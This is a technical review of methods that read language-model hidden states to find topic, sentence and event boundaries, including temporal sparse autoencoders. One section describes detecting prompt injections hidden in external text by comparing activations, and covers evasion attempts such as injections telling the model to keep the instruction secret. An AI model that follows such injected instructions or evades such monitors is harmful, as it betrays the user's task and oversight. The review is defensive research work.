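Suppose a model reads "judges hear cases, lawyers argue" followed by "cooks chop onions, bakers knead". Each state has two coordinates. The first is 1 in the passage about law and −1 in the passage about cooking. The second is 0 for a noun, 1 for a verb and 3 for a comma, whatever the topic. The last column of the table compares the average of the three states before a gap with the average of the three after it.

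| Gap | Distance between neighbours | Distance between three-token averages |
|---|---|---|
| hear / cases | 1.00 | – |
| cases / comma | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| comma / lawyers | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| lawyers / argue | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| **argue / cooks** | **2.24** | **2.24** |
| cooks / chop | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| chop / onions | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| onions / comma | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| comma / bakers | 3.00 | – |

A detector that compares the embeddings of neighbouring tokens has its highest peaks on either side of each comma. If it compares three-token averages instead, the highest peak is at the change of topic.

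Averaging embeddings over a block of tokens helps because token-specific content partly cancels out, while the topic does not. If the token-specific parts are independent, averaging n of them divides their variance by n. In the earlier example, where content that is constant within a text makes up 20% of the variance, the step across the join between two unrelated texts is on average only 12% longer than an ordinary step. With blocks of 16 tokens, the distance across the join is more than twice the distance between neighboring blocks within a text.

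Using blocks makes it harder to locate a boundary precisely. In the table, the averages begin to rise two gaps before the change of topic, so noise could easily move the peak. A brief aside also produces a weaker peak than a lasting change if it is too short to fill a block. A real model may blur the boundary further because its embeddings take several tokens to reflect a new topic.

A detector that compares block averages by cosine similarity should first subtract the mean shared by all the embeddings, because averaging shrinks token-specific content but not that mean. Leaving out the first token is also safer.

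The benefit of averaging may also depend on whether the tokens come from the prompt or are generated by the model. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions, then measured whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to similar images. The average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, better than any single generated token. The average over the prompt scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt.

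A likely reason is that the early tokens of a prompt can't use what comes later. This could also affect segmentation, which usually deals with text that a model reads. But Wang and colleagues tested how well an average represents a whole caption, and a block average could represent its block poorly and still show that two blocks differ.

Another remedy is to look for changes only in the slowly changing part of the state, as Lubana and colleagues do to find event boundaries. A third is to train the detector.

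### Learned boundaries in H-Net

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained a language model called H-Net that learns how to divide its input. It reads bytes (in English, one per letter) and has no tokenizer. A small encoder computes a vector x_t for each byte, and a routing module divides the sequence into chunks. A larger main network then processes one vector per chunk, and a decoder converts the result back to bytes.

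The routing module multiplies the current vector by one learned matrix and the previous vector by another, then turns their cosine into a boundary probability:

q_t = W_q x_t, k_{t−1} = W_k x_{t−1}

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

A new chunk starts wherever p_t is at least 0.5, that is, where the cosine is 0 or less. The first byte always starts a chunk.

This threshold would be useless for raw states with a large common mean. In the imaginary Coin model, where every state is (10, 1) or (10, −1), two different neighbours have a cosine of 0.98. Their boundary probability would be 0.01, so the model would never start a new chunk. If both matrices discard the first coordinate, the same neighbours become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1 and a boundary probability of 1. Learned matrices can therefore suppress a direction that dominates the raw cosine, whether that direction comes from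 a common mean or a single large coordinate.

The matrices can also stop the rule from measuring change. Suppose that W_k keeps only the coordinate that is always 10 and moves it to the second place, so that k_{t−1} is (0, 10) at every position. If W_q still discards the first coordinate, the model starts a new chunk whenever the current state is (10, −1), regardless of the previous state. A mean shared by all states would let the module classify single bytes in this way, for example by recognizing a space without comparing it with the byte before it. H-Net's boundary signal is therefore a learned function of two states, not the length or direction of their difference.

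In one ablation (a test that removes a component), Hwang and colleagues replaced the cosine rule with a probability predicted from each vector alone. Chunk sizes became less stable during training and predictions got somewhat worse, so comparing neighbours seems to help, though removing the module that blends uncertain chunks with earlier ones hurt performance more. This ablation of the cosine rule doesn't show that the two matrices are necessary, because the encoder is also trained and might learn to produce vectors that work with a plain cosine.

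H-Net learns where to place boundaries without labelled boundaries to train on. Its training objective combines next-byte prediction with a term that pushes the boundary rate toward a value the researchers choose, such as one boundary in every six bytes.

To test whether learning the boundaries is worthwhile, they compared learned boundaries with ones set by simpler rules, in models given the same data and about the same computation. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better, and average accuracy over seven benchmarks. The larger models use as much computation as an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters.

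| How the model forms chunks | Error, smaller models | Accuracy, smaller models | Error, larger models | Accuracy, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6% | – | – |
| At spaces and similar characters | 0.755 | 53.4% | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| Learned, one level | 0.755 | 53.6% | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| Learned, two levels | 0.743 | 55.5% | 0.715 | 58.2% |

Learned boundaries clearly beat chunks of fixed length. With one level of chunks, smaller models with learned boundaries only matched those that split at spaces, and larger models did slightly worse. The two-level version did best, but it also has a level of hierarchy that the space rule lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the boundaries.

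The advantage is clearer for Chinese, which does not put spaces between words. The two-level H-Net had an error of 0.703 on Chinese, compared with 0.748 for splitting at space-like characters and 0.740 for an ordinary transformer with a tokenizer. On computer code, the learned and space-based versions performed almost equally well.

The one-level model mostly puts its boundaries at spaces. The second level of the two-level model sometimes joins words into units such as "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers removed spaces from a sample text, the model often still separated the words, so it doesn't rely only on spaces. These examples were not scored against human annotation, but they suggest that H-Net mainly finds words and short phrases. A change in the type of symbol is a useful cue for finding those, but it would cause false alarms in a search for topics.

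### Sentence endings in a language model

He and colleagues examined larger units. They propose that people end a sentence when several demands on processing build up, and that grammatical completeness allows an ending but doesn't require one. To look for traces of such endings in Qwen3-4B, they lined up the hidden-state measures by each word's position relative to the end of its sentence, then averaged them across the Natural Stories corpus.

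They standardized every coordinate within each story before comparing words. The cosine distance between successive words peaked at the first word of a new sentence. They also measured curvature in the last layer, here defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between successive differences. Curvature rose just before the end of a sentence, fell to its minimum at the final word and then recovered. They describe this as a brief straightening of the path.

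They also tested whether sentence endings have an effect beyond that of more gradual changes in difficulty. Their regressions included the number of unresolved grammatical links, the cost of resolving links at the current word, the word's dissimilarity in meaning to the preceding four words, its position in the story, and which story it came from. Adding a variable marking sentence-final words greatly improved predictions of curvature, but only slightly improved predictions of cosine distance and surprisal.

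The timing of the variable may partly explain this contrast. Cosine distance and surprisal both peak one word after the word the variable marks, so marking the first word of the next sentence would be a fairer test of these two measures.

The straightening may have a simple cause too. He and colleagues count punctuation as part of the word before it, so the averaged state of the final word usually includes a full stop. Suppose that all token states are independent and equally variable, and that each word is one token. Averaging the final word with its full stop halves the variance of that word's state, which changes the expected curvature as follows. (This is an original calculation, which uses the ratio of average dot products to average lengths.)

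| Word | Expected curvature for independent states |
|---|---|
| Earlier words | 1.50 |
| Last word but one | 1.58 |
| Final word, averaged with a full stop | 1.33 |
| First word of the next sentence | 1.58 |

The rise before the end and the minimum at the final word match the measured pattern, although nothing in this example keeps its direction. The averaging would not affect cosine distance, because the expected cosine of independent states is 0 whatever their lengths, so it could also help explain why the sentence-final variable mattered more for curvature. The size of the effect in a real model is uncertain, since full stops can have unusual states. Repeating the measurement without punctuation tokens, or comparing final words with words before a comma, would show how much of the straightening remains.

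Even a real average difference would not be enough to make a good detector. The researchers aligned the measures to known sentence endings, and searching for full stops would find most of these without a language model. Curvature at a word also depends on the next word, so a detector that uses curvature has to wait for that word.

A harder test is to predict boundaries that people hear in speech. He et al. used boundaries that 50 listeners marked in 97 extracts while following a transcript without sentence punctuation. They predicted these from properties of the text rather than from hidden states. One property was the dissimilarity between a word's fixed vector and the average vector of the preceding four words. This is a version of the basic detector with a block on only one side.

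An increase of one standard deviation in this dissimilarity raised the odds of a boundary by 16%, after accounting for grammar, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and the other processing costs. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of unresolved links lowered the odds by 31%. Similarity between words therefore helps somewhat to predict where people hear boundaries, but grammatical structure seems to matter more. Using hidden states on the same data would show whether they add any information about boundaries beyond what the fixed vectors provide.

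### Before and after reading an external text

Differences over longer spans can avoid the problem of changing token types if the researcher measures both states at the same token. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used this approach to detect prompt injection. In their setting, a user gives a model a task and some external text, such as a web page, where an attacker may have hidden another instruction. They call the model's departure from the user's task "task drift".

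They run the model once with the user's task alone and once with the task followed by the external text. Both prompts end with the same request to list the tasks that the model is about to carry out. They take the hidden state at the last token each time and subtract:

difference = state with the external text − state without it

The last token is the same in both runs, so its average contribution cancels in the difference. What the model encodes about the user's task should also partly cancel. The rest of the difference reflects what the external text changed, including harmless changes caused by its topic, so the length of the difference alone would be a poor way to detect harmful changes.

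Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on differences computed from about 418,000 clean texts and as many with injected instructions. They also trained a small network to map states to vectors that are close together for clean texts and far apart for injected ones. Both methods learn which changes indicate an injection instead of relying on the raw length of the difference.

The results are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance). The linear classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.99 in the best layer of each of six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The test included malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards) that were absent from training.

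The main test may be flawed because its clean texts came from one question-answering dataset and most of its injected texts from another. Two further tests took both kinds of text from the same dataset, so they are more informative. The table gives the AUC for the smallest model, Phi-3 3.8B.

| Test | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.724 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
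| Injected question about the same paragraph | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Same, but clean texts contain the question as ordinary prose | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The second row shows that the classifier does not depend on a change of topic. (The paper prints identical figures for a separate test with translation tasks, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) The third row is the strongest evidence. When the clean texts contained phrases like "you may be wondering" followed by the same question, the classifier did little better than chance on the early layers, but on the later ones it still distinguished the question from an instruction to answer it. The classifier could still be responding to the wording of requests, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear what the states capture.

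Another experiment suggests that the signal reflects more than the text's wording. Mixtral 8x7B summarized ordinary chat logs, which are full of requests made to another system. As the instructions to ignore those requests became firmer, the average distance fell from 1.15 to 0.54. Clean texts averaged 0.55 and injected ones 1.57. The chats were the same each time, so the change must have come from how the model processed them. Harmless text can therefore produce a large distance if the user's request is worded loosely.

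However, average distances were similar whether the model carried out the injected instruction, refused it or ignored it, so the method is better for detecting an instruction than for predicting whether the model will follow it.

The difference can also show roughly where the instruction begins. When the researchers extended the external text one word at a time, the distance began to rise at the start of the injected instruction and kept growing, which looks more like gradual accumulation than a single peak at the boundary.

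Simpler ways of taking the difference worked nearly as well. In one test on Mistral 7B, the final request was left out and the last token of each prompt was used, so the two tokens could differ. The linear classifier still reached an AUC of 0.995 or more from layer 7 onward. In layer 0, its AUC was 0.894, up from 0.701 with the request, possibly because a third of the injected instructions come at the end of the text, where the last token itself may reveal them.

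On the main test, the classifier also did better than two products that read the text directly, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard. On a more varied private dataset, it scored 0.934, below the 0.959 of Prompt Shields, whose training data were similar to that dataset. After retraining on similar data, the classifier reached 0.989.

These comparisons support using hidden states instead of text, but they don't show that subtraction is necessary. That would require evidence that the same linear classifier does worse on the state after the external text alone than on the difference between that state and the earlier one.

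A secure detector must also withstand attackers who know about it. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried injections that told the model to keep the new instruction secret, or claimed that it was a step toward the original task. Distances stayed far above those for clean texts. But both attacks were written by hand, and an attacker who could optimize a text against the classifier would be a much harder test. Abdelnabi and colleagues also started a public competition for such attacks.

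### From one conversation turn to the next

*Geometry of Divergence* looks for a different kind of drift, in which a model gradually strays from its goal during a long task. It takes one hidden state per turn, at the last token of the user's input, and subtracts each turn's state from the next turn's. Its main signal, κ, is the cosine of the angle between two successive differences, so it depends only on their directions. A second signal, the variance slope, measures whether the states spread out or draw together as the conversation continues.

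In all six combinations of task and model, average κ was 0.03 to 0.15 higher in successful episodes than in failed ones. Failed episodes also had lower variance slopes, although the difference was not statistically significant in either airline customer-service setting.

The type of action matters here in the same way as the type of token in the earlier example. In the airline task, sequences of three consecutive replies to the user made up 23.6% of all three-action sequences in failed episodes and 9.1% in successful ones. If replying produces different states from looking up a record, this difference in frequency alone could change κ. But the signals also separated successes from failures within sequences of three replies, which is evidence that the mix of actions doesn't explain the whole result. The separation was poor within sequences made up mostly of lookups.

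The researchers then used the signals to decide when a model should reason at length before acting. The table gives the share of tasks completed by two Qwen3 models in simulated customer service. Every policy decides at each turn whether to reason, except the first two columns' fixed rules and constant reasoning. The policies that decide at each turn also reason on the first two turns.

| Setting | Never reason | First two turns only | Always reason | Variance slope | κ | Trained classifier |
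|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 14B | 28.6% | 36.1% | 30.7% | 39.3% | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| Airline, 14B | 19.6% | 34.8% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 38.4% | 42.0% |
| Retail, 32B | 34.7% | 40.5% | 38.4% | 41.2% | 44.2% | 40.5% |
| Airline, 32B | 13.6% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 32.8% | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Average | 24.1% | 34.9% | 35.3% | 38.1% | 39.4% | 39.7% |

The paper's main result is an increase from 24.1% with no reasoning to 39.6% with the better of the two signals in each of the four settings, which amounts to choosing the signal after seeing the results. Reasoning on the first two turns, the part of the policy that doesn't use hidden states, achieves 34.9%, and κ adds about 4.5 percentage points to that. In the airline task with the larger model, always reasoning did better than either signal.

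The choice of threshold may account for some of the remaining gain. For the smaller model in the retail task, thresholds of −0.15, −0.20 and −0.25 gave success rates of 38.8%, 39.7% and 36.3%. The last rate is about the same as the rate from reasoning only on the first two turns. The table uses different thresholds for κ in different settings, which favors κ unless the thresholds were chosen on separate tasks.

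A simpler trigger also came close to κ. In the retail task with the smaller model, reasoning whenever a classifier expected the next action to be a lookup gave 39.3%, compared with 39.7% for κ. In the airline task, the best trigger of this kind was an expected reply, which gave 37.2%, compared with 38.4% for κ. Unlike these triggers, κ doesn't require choosing an action for each task, though it does need a threshold.

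The explanation also doesn't fit the variance-slope policy, which starts reasoning when the slope is high, even though successful episodes had higher slopes. The policy should therefore tend to start reasoning in episodes that are going well, yet on average it did better than reasoning only on the first two turns. Its gain may come from additional reasoning spread over the conversation, not from detecting failure. A policy that reasons on the same number of randomly chosen turns would test this for both signals.

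## Separating persistent content from new content

Subtracting the previous hidden state from the current one gives the error of a prediction that nothing will change. That prediction is poor if most of the state changes at every token. Researchers have therefore trained networks to identify which content carries over, so that only the rest counts as new.

### How much of the previous state to subtract

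Suppose a single coordinate has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.3 between neighbouring tokens. If its value is 2 at one token, the best linear prediction for the next token is 0.6. If the next value is exactly 0.6, the prediction error, h_t − 0.3h_{t−1}, is 0, but the difference, h_t − h_{t−1}, is −1.4.

In general, the variance of h_t − ah_{t−1} is 1 − 2aρ(1) + a². With ρ(1) = 0.3, this is 1.4 for plain subtraction and 0.91 for a = 0.3, which is the minimum. Plain subtraction therefore leaves more variance than subtracting nothing, and it reduces the variance only when the autocorrelation is above 0.5. The excess comes from the old state:

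h_t − h_{t−1} = (h_t − 0.3h_{t−1}) − 0.7h_{t−1}

The difference between consecutive states is the new content at this token minus 70% of the previous state. These two terms are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.91 and 0.49.

Scaled subtraction, unlike plain subtraction, does not cancel the common mean, so the mean has to be removed first. If the states still contain m, then h_t − 0.3h_{t−1} contains 0.7m. In a layer where m has nine times the squared length of the varying part, the squared length of this leftover would be almost five times the 0.91 that is of interest.

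A single autocorrelation coefficient averages over content that changes at different rates. An overall value of 0.3 could come from slow content with a third of the variance and an autocorrelation of 0.9, combined with fast content that is unrelated from token to token.

| What is subtracted | Slow variance left | Fast variance left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The whole previous state | 0.07 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
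| 0.3 of the previous state | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 of the slow content only | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Plain subtraction deals with the slow content almost perfectly and doubles the fast content. Doing better requires knowing which directions are slow.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis to learn this separation. It splits each state into a predictable part, built from earlier states in the same text, and a new part. Both parts use a dictionary D, a learned table of directions like the one in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

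1. An encoder multiplies each state by Dᵀ and sets negative values to zero. This gives every state a code, with one number per direction.
2. An attention layer compares the code of h_t with the codes of earlier states and takes a weighted average based on them. The result is the predictable code, P_t.
3. The method subtracts DP_t from h_t, and a sparse encoder turns the remainder into the new code, N_t, which has only a few active entries.
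4. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h_t − D(P_t + N_t)‖² while keeping N_t sparse. It places no limit on how many entries of P_t are active.

"Predictable" has a special meaning here because the current state, h_t, helps determine the weights in step 2. A true forecast would use weights chosen without h_t. Suppose a name appears once, then again 200 tokens later. The attention layer can match the second occurrence to the first and reconstruct much of it, so the name counts as predictable even if nobody could have forecast its return.

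The table shows the share of variance each version explains in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. TopK and BatchTopK are ordinary sparse autoencoders that limit the number of active features per token or per batch. The prediction-only version is a separate network trained without the new part.

| Text | TopK | BatchTopK | Full temporal method | Its predictable part alone | Its new part alone | Prediction-only version |
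|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 71% | 72% | 73% | 11% | 64% | 29% |
| Web text | 78% | 79% | 79% | 17% | 66% | 40% |
| Code | 75% | 75% | 75% | 14% | 65% | 33% |

The full method reconstructs states as well as the ordinary autoencoders do, but it needs a much larger network. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik report in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that the method's attention module has about a billion parameters, and that the method reconstructs less accurately than their own when both have an equivalent budget.

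The predictable part accounts for 74 to 80% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11 to 17% of the variance. These quantities are different, since a constant vector can be long and explain no variance. Lubana and colleagues nonetheless describe the 80% length figure as consistent with their earlier estimate that context explains up to 80% of a state's variance.

The common mean is such a vector, and the objective as written has no separate constant term to account for it. The reconstruction errors also suggest that the predictable part supplies something close to the mean. Without this part, the squared error is 25 to 31 times larger, yet the new part still explains about 65% of the variance, so most of what is missing must be a nearly constant offset. Subtracting the common mean before training would show how much of the predictable part is specific to each text.

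Training scores only the sum of the two parts, so the predictable part doesn't have to contribute. Lubana and colleagues saw the parts compete during training, and in some runs the new part suddenly became dominant. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama until they switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a deeper Llama layer, about 81% of the way through the network, the predictable part never became dominant. They suggest later layers discard context that isn't needed for the next prediction. They also propose scoring the two parts separately, so the predictable part has to reconstruct the state by itself.

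### Story events, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

For the event test, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and label the events, then checked that the labels looked sensible. They subtracted the mean from each kind of code and compared the cosine similarity of tokens within the same event and across different events. The predictable codes were much more similar within events than across them. Ordinary autoencoder codes and the new codes showed little similarity within or across events, and clustering them tended to group repeated words, such as every "and", instead of neighbouring passages.

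Subtracting the mean rules out the common mean as an explanation, but not averaging. The predictable code is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and averages at nearby positions share most of their inputs. Suppose all the states are independent and each code is the plain average of the last ten. If we cut the text into arbitrary blocks of ten tokens, codes from the same block have an average similarity of 0.63, and codes from adjacent blocks have one of 0.17. There are no events in this text at all. (This and the other calculations for averages of independent states are original.)

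A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some with an event boundary between them and some without. It would also include a running average of the raw states as a baseline. The clusters of predictable codes seemed to line up with events in the example stories, which arbitrary blocks would not do, so the attention layer may well be tracking events in the narrative. But the reported averages can't show how much better it does this than a running average would.

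When the researchers added noise to the states, the predictable codes kept their block structure, and reconstruction got worse more slowly than with ordinary autoencoders. Averaging could also explain part of both findings, because it reduces independent noise.

Lubana and colleagues also find that the predictable codes follow smooth, fairly straight paths, which they relate to temporal straightening. The angle between successive differences is 120° for independent states, but 90° for a running average of two or more such states, because successive differences no longer share a state. Averaging therefore makes the path look straighter without requiring any ability to extrapolate it.

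They also used a Fourier transform to split the states of each story into slow and fast variations, then measured how closely each kind of code matched each part. A score of 1 means that the same pairs of tokens are similar in both the code and that part.

| Code | Match with slow variations | Match with fast variations |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
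| Ordinary sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

This result shows that the method separates slow content from fast content. A running average would also match the slow half better, so the result doesn't show that the method has found the right slow content.

The garden-path test used 50 ambiguous sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, and 50 controls such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes over the subject, verb and object and compared the averages. Similarities between the predictable codes were nearly the same in both kinds of sentence, while those between the other codes differed a lot. In example sentences, clustering the predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading.

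They conclude that the predictable part captures the correct parse. But a code that ignored the ambiguity would also give the same similarities in both kinds of sentence. The state at "man" also can't reflect the later words that settle the parse, because Gemma processes text from left to right. A more convincing test would check whether the codes at or after "the boat" predict the model's parse.

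For dialogue, they took the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations and projected the codes onto a two-dimensional map. Only the predictable codes cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. They also formed a gradient from early to late tokens. The analyzer worked on the chat-tuned model even though it had been trained on the base model. Most conversations had only one turn in this window, so the user's tokens came first and the assistant's came later. A code that tracked position alone would therefore separate the speakers to some extent. Conversations with many short turns would show whether the codes track the speaker or only position.

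### Temporal Sparse Autoencoders

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, assigns 20% of an autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. It trains the high-level features to reconstruct the state as well as they can alone, and the low-level features to supply what is missing. The method has no attention layer and does not average over tokens.

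An extra loss term compares the high-level features at one token with those at the previous token and with those from other texts in the batch. It is low when the cosine with the previous token is high and the cosines with the other texts are low. In a batch of two texts, if the cosine is 1 with the previous token and 0 with the other text, each half of the term equals −log(e/(e + 1)), or 0.31. If the features are the same everywhere, every cosine is 1 and each half rises to log 2, or 0.69.

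The term therefore does not reward the common mean, which is an advantage over Temporal Feature Analysis. But it gives the highest reward to a feature that stays constant throughout a text and differs between texts. In the imaginary Topic model, the coordinate that separates law from cooking would satisfy the term, even though nothing in that model changes gradually.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the results for Gemma. The smoothness score is based on each active feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the length of the step, so a lower score means smoother features. A Matryoshka autoencoder has the same two groups of features but no temporal term.

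| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Smoothness, all features | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 75% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 75% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK | 76% | 0.13 | – | – |

Reconstruction quality barely drops. The features as a whole are no smoother than BatchTopK's, so the temporal term mainly sorts slow content into one group and fast content into the other. Other measures of smoothness show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. The ratio of fast to slow variation in the high-level group fell only from 0.77 to 0.75 by a Fourier measure, but from 7.94 to 3.85 by a wavelet measure.

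To find out what the features contain, the researchers trained simple classifiers on exam questions. The temporal features predicted a question's subject and which question a token came from better than the baselines did, and predicted parts of speech about as well. The gain on subjects is more informative, because the objective directly rewards features that identify the text but provides no information about which questions share a subject.

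When the researchers paired each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, the features became better at recognizing a particular text but not at representing its meaning. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, while accuracy fell by 0.02 on subjects and 0.10 on parts of speech. A plain penalty on change was not enough by itself. When it replaced the comparison between texts, accuracy fell by 0.07 on subjects and 0.10 on questions.

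### Checking that slow features are not an artefact

A method that rewards slow features will tend to find some, but what their smoothness shows depends on the method. Temporal Feature Analysis computes its predictable codes from many tokens, so they would be smooth even if the states were independent. After training, a temporal autoencoder encodes one state at a time, so its features could not stay similar from token to token on new text if the states were independent. Their smoothness is therefore better evidence that the states contain persistent content, though not that this content is meaningful.

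Luo and colleagues provide a useful control by using ordinary autoencoders, which are not trained to favor slowly changing features. They measured how long later states remained shifted in a feature's direction after it switched on. They then repeated the measurement on texts made by joining sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes any continuing subject. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the shift faded more slowly in real documents than in the joined texts.

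They also tried to improve the reconstruction of a state by adding the feature activations from a given number of tokens earlier, each with its own fitted weight. This helped on held-out text when the activations came from the same document, though less at longer lags, and did not help when they came from the shuffled documents. So real text has some persistence even before a temporal objective encourages it, which agrees with the runs of active features that Cagnetta and Acevedo counted.

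Luo and colleagues reasonably criticize the two earlier methods for fixing in advance which part of the code should be slow. Their method is close to the scaled subtraction at the start of this section, but it learns a separate coefficient, λ, for each feature. Each feature's accumulated value is λ times its previous value plus 1 − λ times its new activation, so these values are also smooth partly by construction. Most features turned out to be fast, and a few were very slow.

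Features should also be tested for usefulness, because their smoothness score can rise even as they become less useful. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares training for consistency across video frames with smoothing an ordinary autoencoder's features afterward. Smoothing raised the correlation between neighbouring frames slightly, from 0.277 to 0.28, but cut a classifier's accuracy from 19.1% to 7.1%. Training with a contrastive term raised the correlation to 0.299 and the accuracy to 20.2%. The same comparison would work for text.

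### Assumptions and interventions

The methods make different assumptions about what persists, and they need different amounts of data.

| Method | What it treats as persistent | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | The whole previous state | Two neighbouring states |
| Scaled subtraction | A fixed fraction of the previous state | Estimates of the mean and autocorrelation |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Whatever a weighted average of earlier states can reconstruct | Whole sequences (a billion tokens in the main experiments) |
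| Temporal autoencoder | Whatever neighbours share and other texts lack | Pairs of neighbouring states from many texts |

Plain subtraction needs no training, but it removes most persistent content. It also mixes in the previous token with a minus sign. The trained methods avoid this, which is an advantage for studying new content. But their papers compare them with other autoencoders, not with scaled subtraction or a running average, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit requires a large trained network.

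Interventions give some evidence that the separated parts affect a model's output. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma a long random walk over nine words arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, then edited the predictable part of the last state to match a different square. The model's predictions changed to that square's neighbours for four of the nine squares. The researchers write in the main text that no other code allowed such edits, but they report in the appendix that two of the four squares also responded to edits of the new part. This is a modest success on one artificial task, and they leave larger causal tests to future work.

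Bhalla and colleagues strengthened one feature at a time while Gemma wrote text, and had a Llama model grade whether the intended concept appeared and whether the text was coherent. Across 30 features, the temporal autoencoder gave a better trade-off between concept and coherence than the Matryoshka autoencoders. Strengthening a Matryoshka feature too much often made Gemma repeat a single token. These results show that strengthening a feature can change the output in the intended way, but not that Gemma relies on the slow features when nobody edits them. Testing that would require removing the features and measuring the effect on predictions.

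Luo and colleagues also report that slow features affect the judgement of a model that monitors long texts for prompt injection. This is closer to a practical use, but the result is for their own method. They retrained temporal autoencoders as a baseline. Apart from such comparisons, the 2026 follow-up work does not seem to independently repeat the tests on story events, ambiguous sentences or dialogue.

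*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that neither slowness nor predictability is a reliable sign of meaning, because a repeated word can make a feature stable and an important contrast can be predictable from context. The survey proposes an experiment that independently varies continuity of meaning, repetition of words and the amount of new information. For example, one passage could stay on the subject of rivers without repeating any nouns, while another repeats "bank" as it moves from rivers to loans. A feature that follows the subject should stay active throughout the first passage and switch off partway through the second, and removing it should change the model's predictions accordingly.
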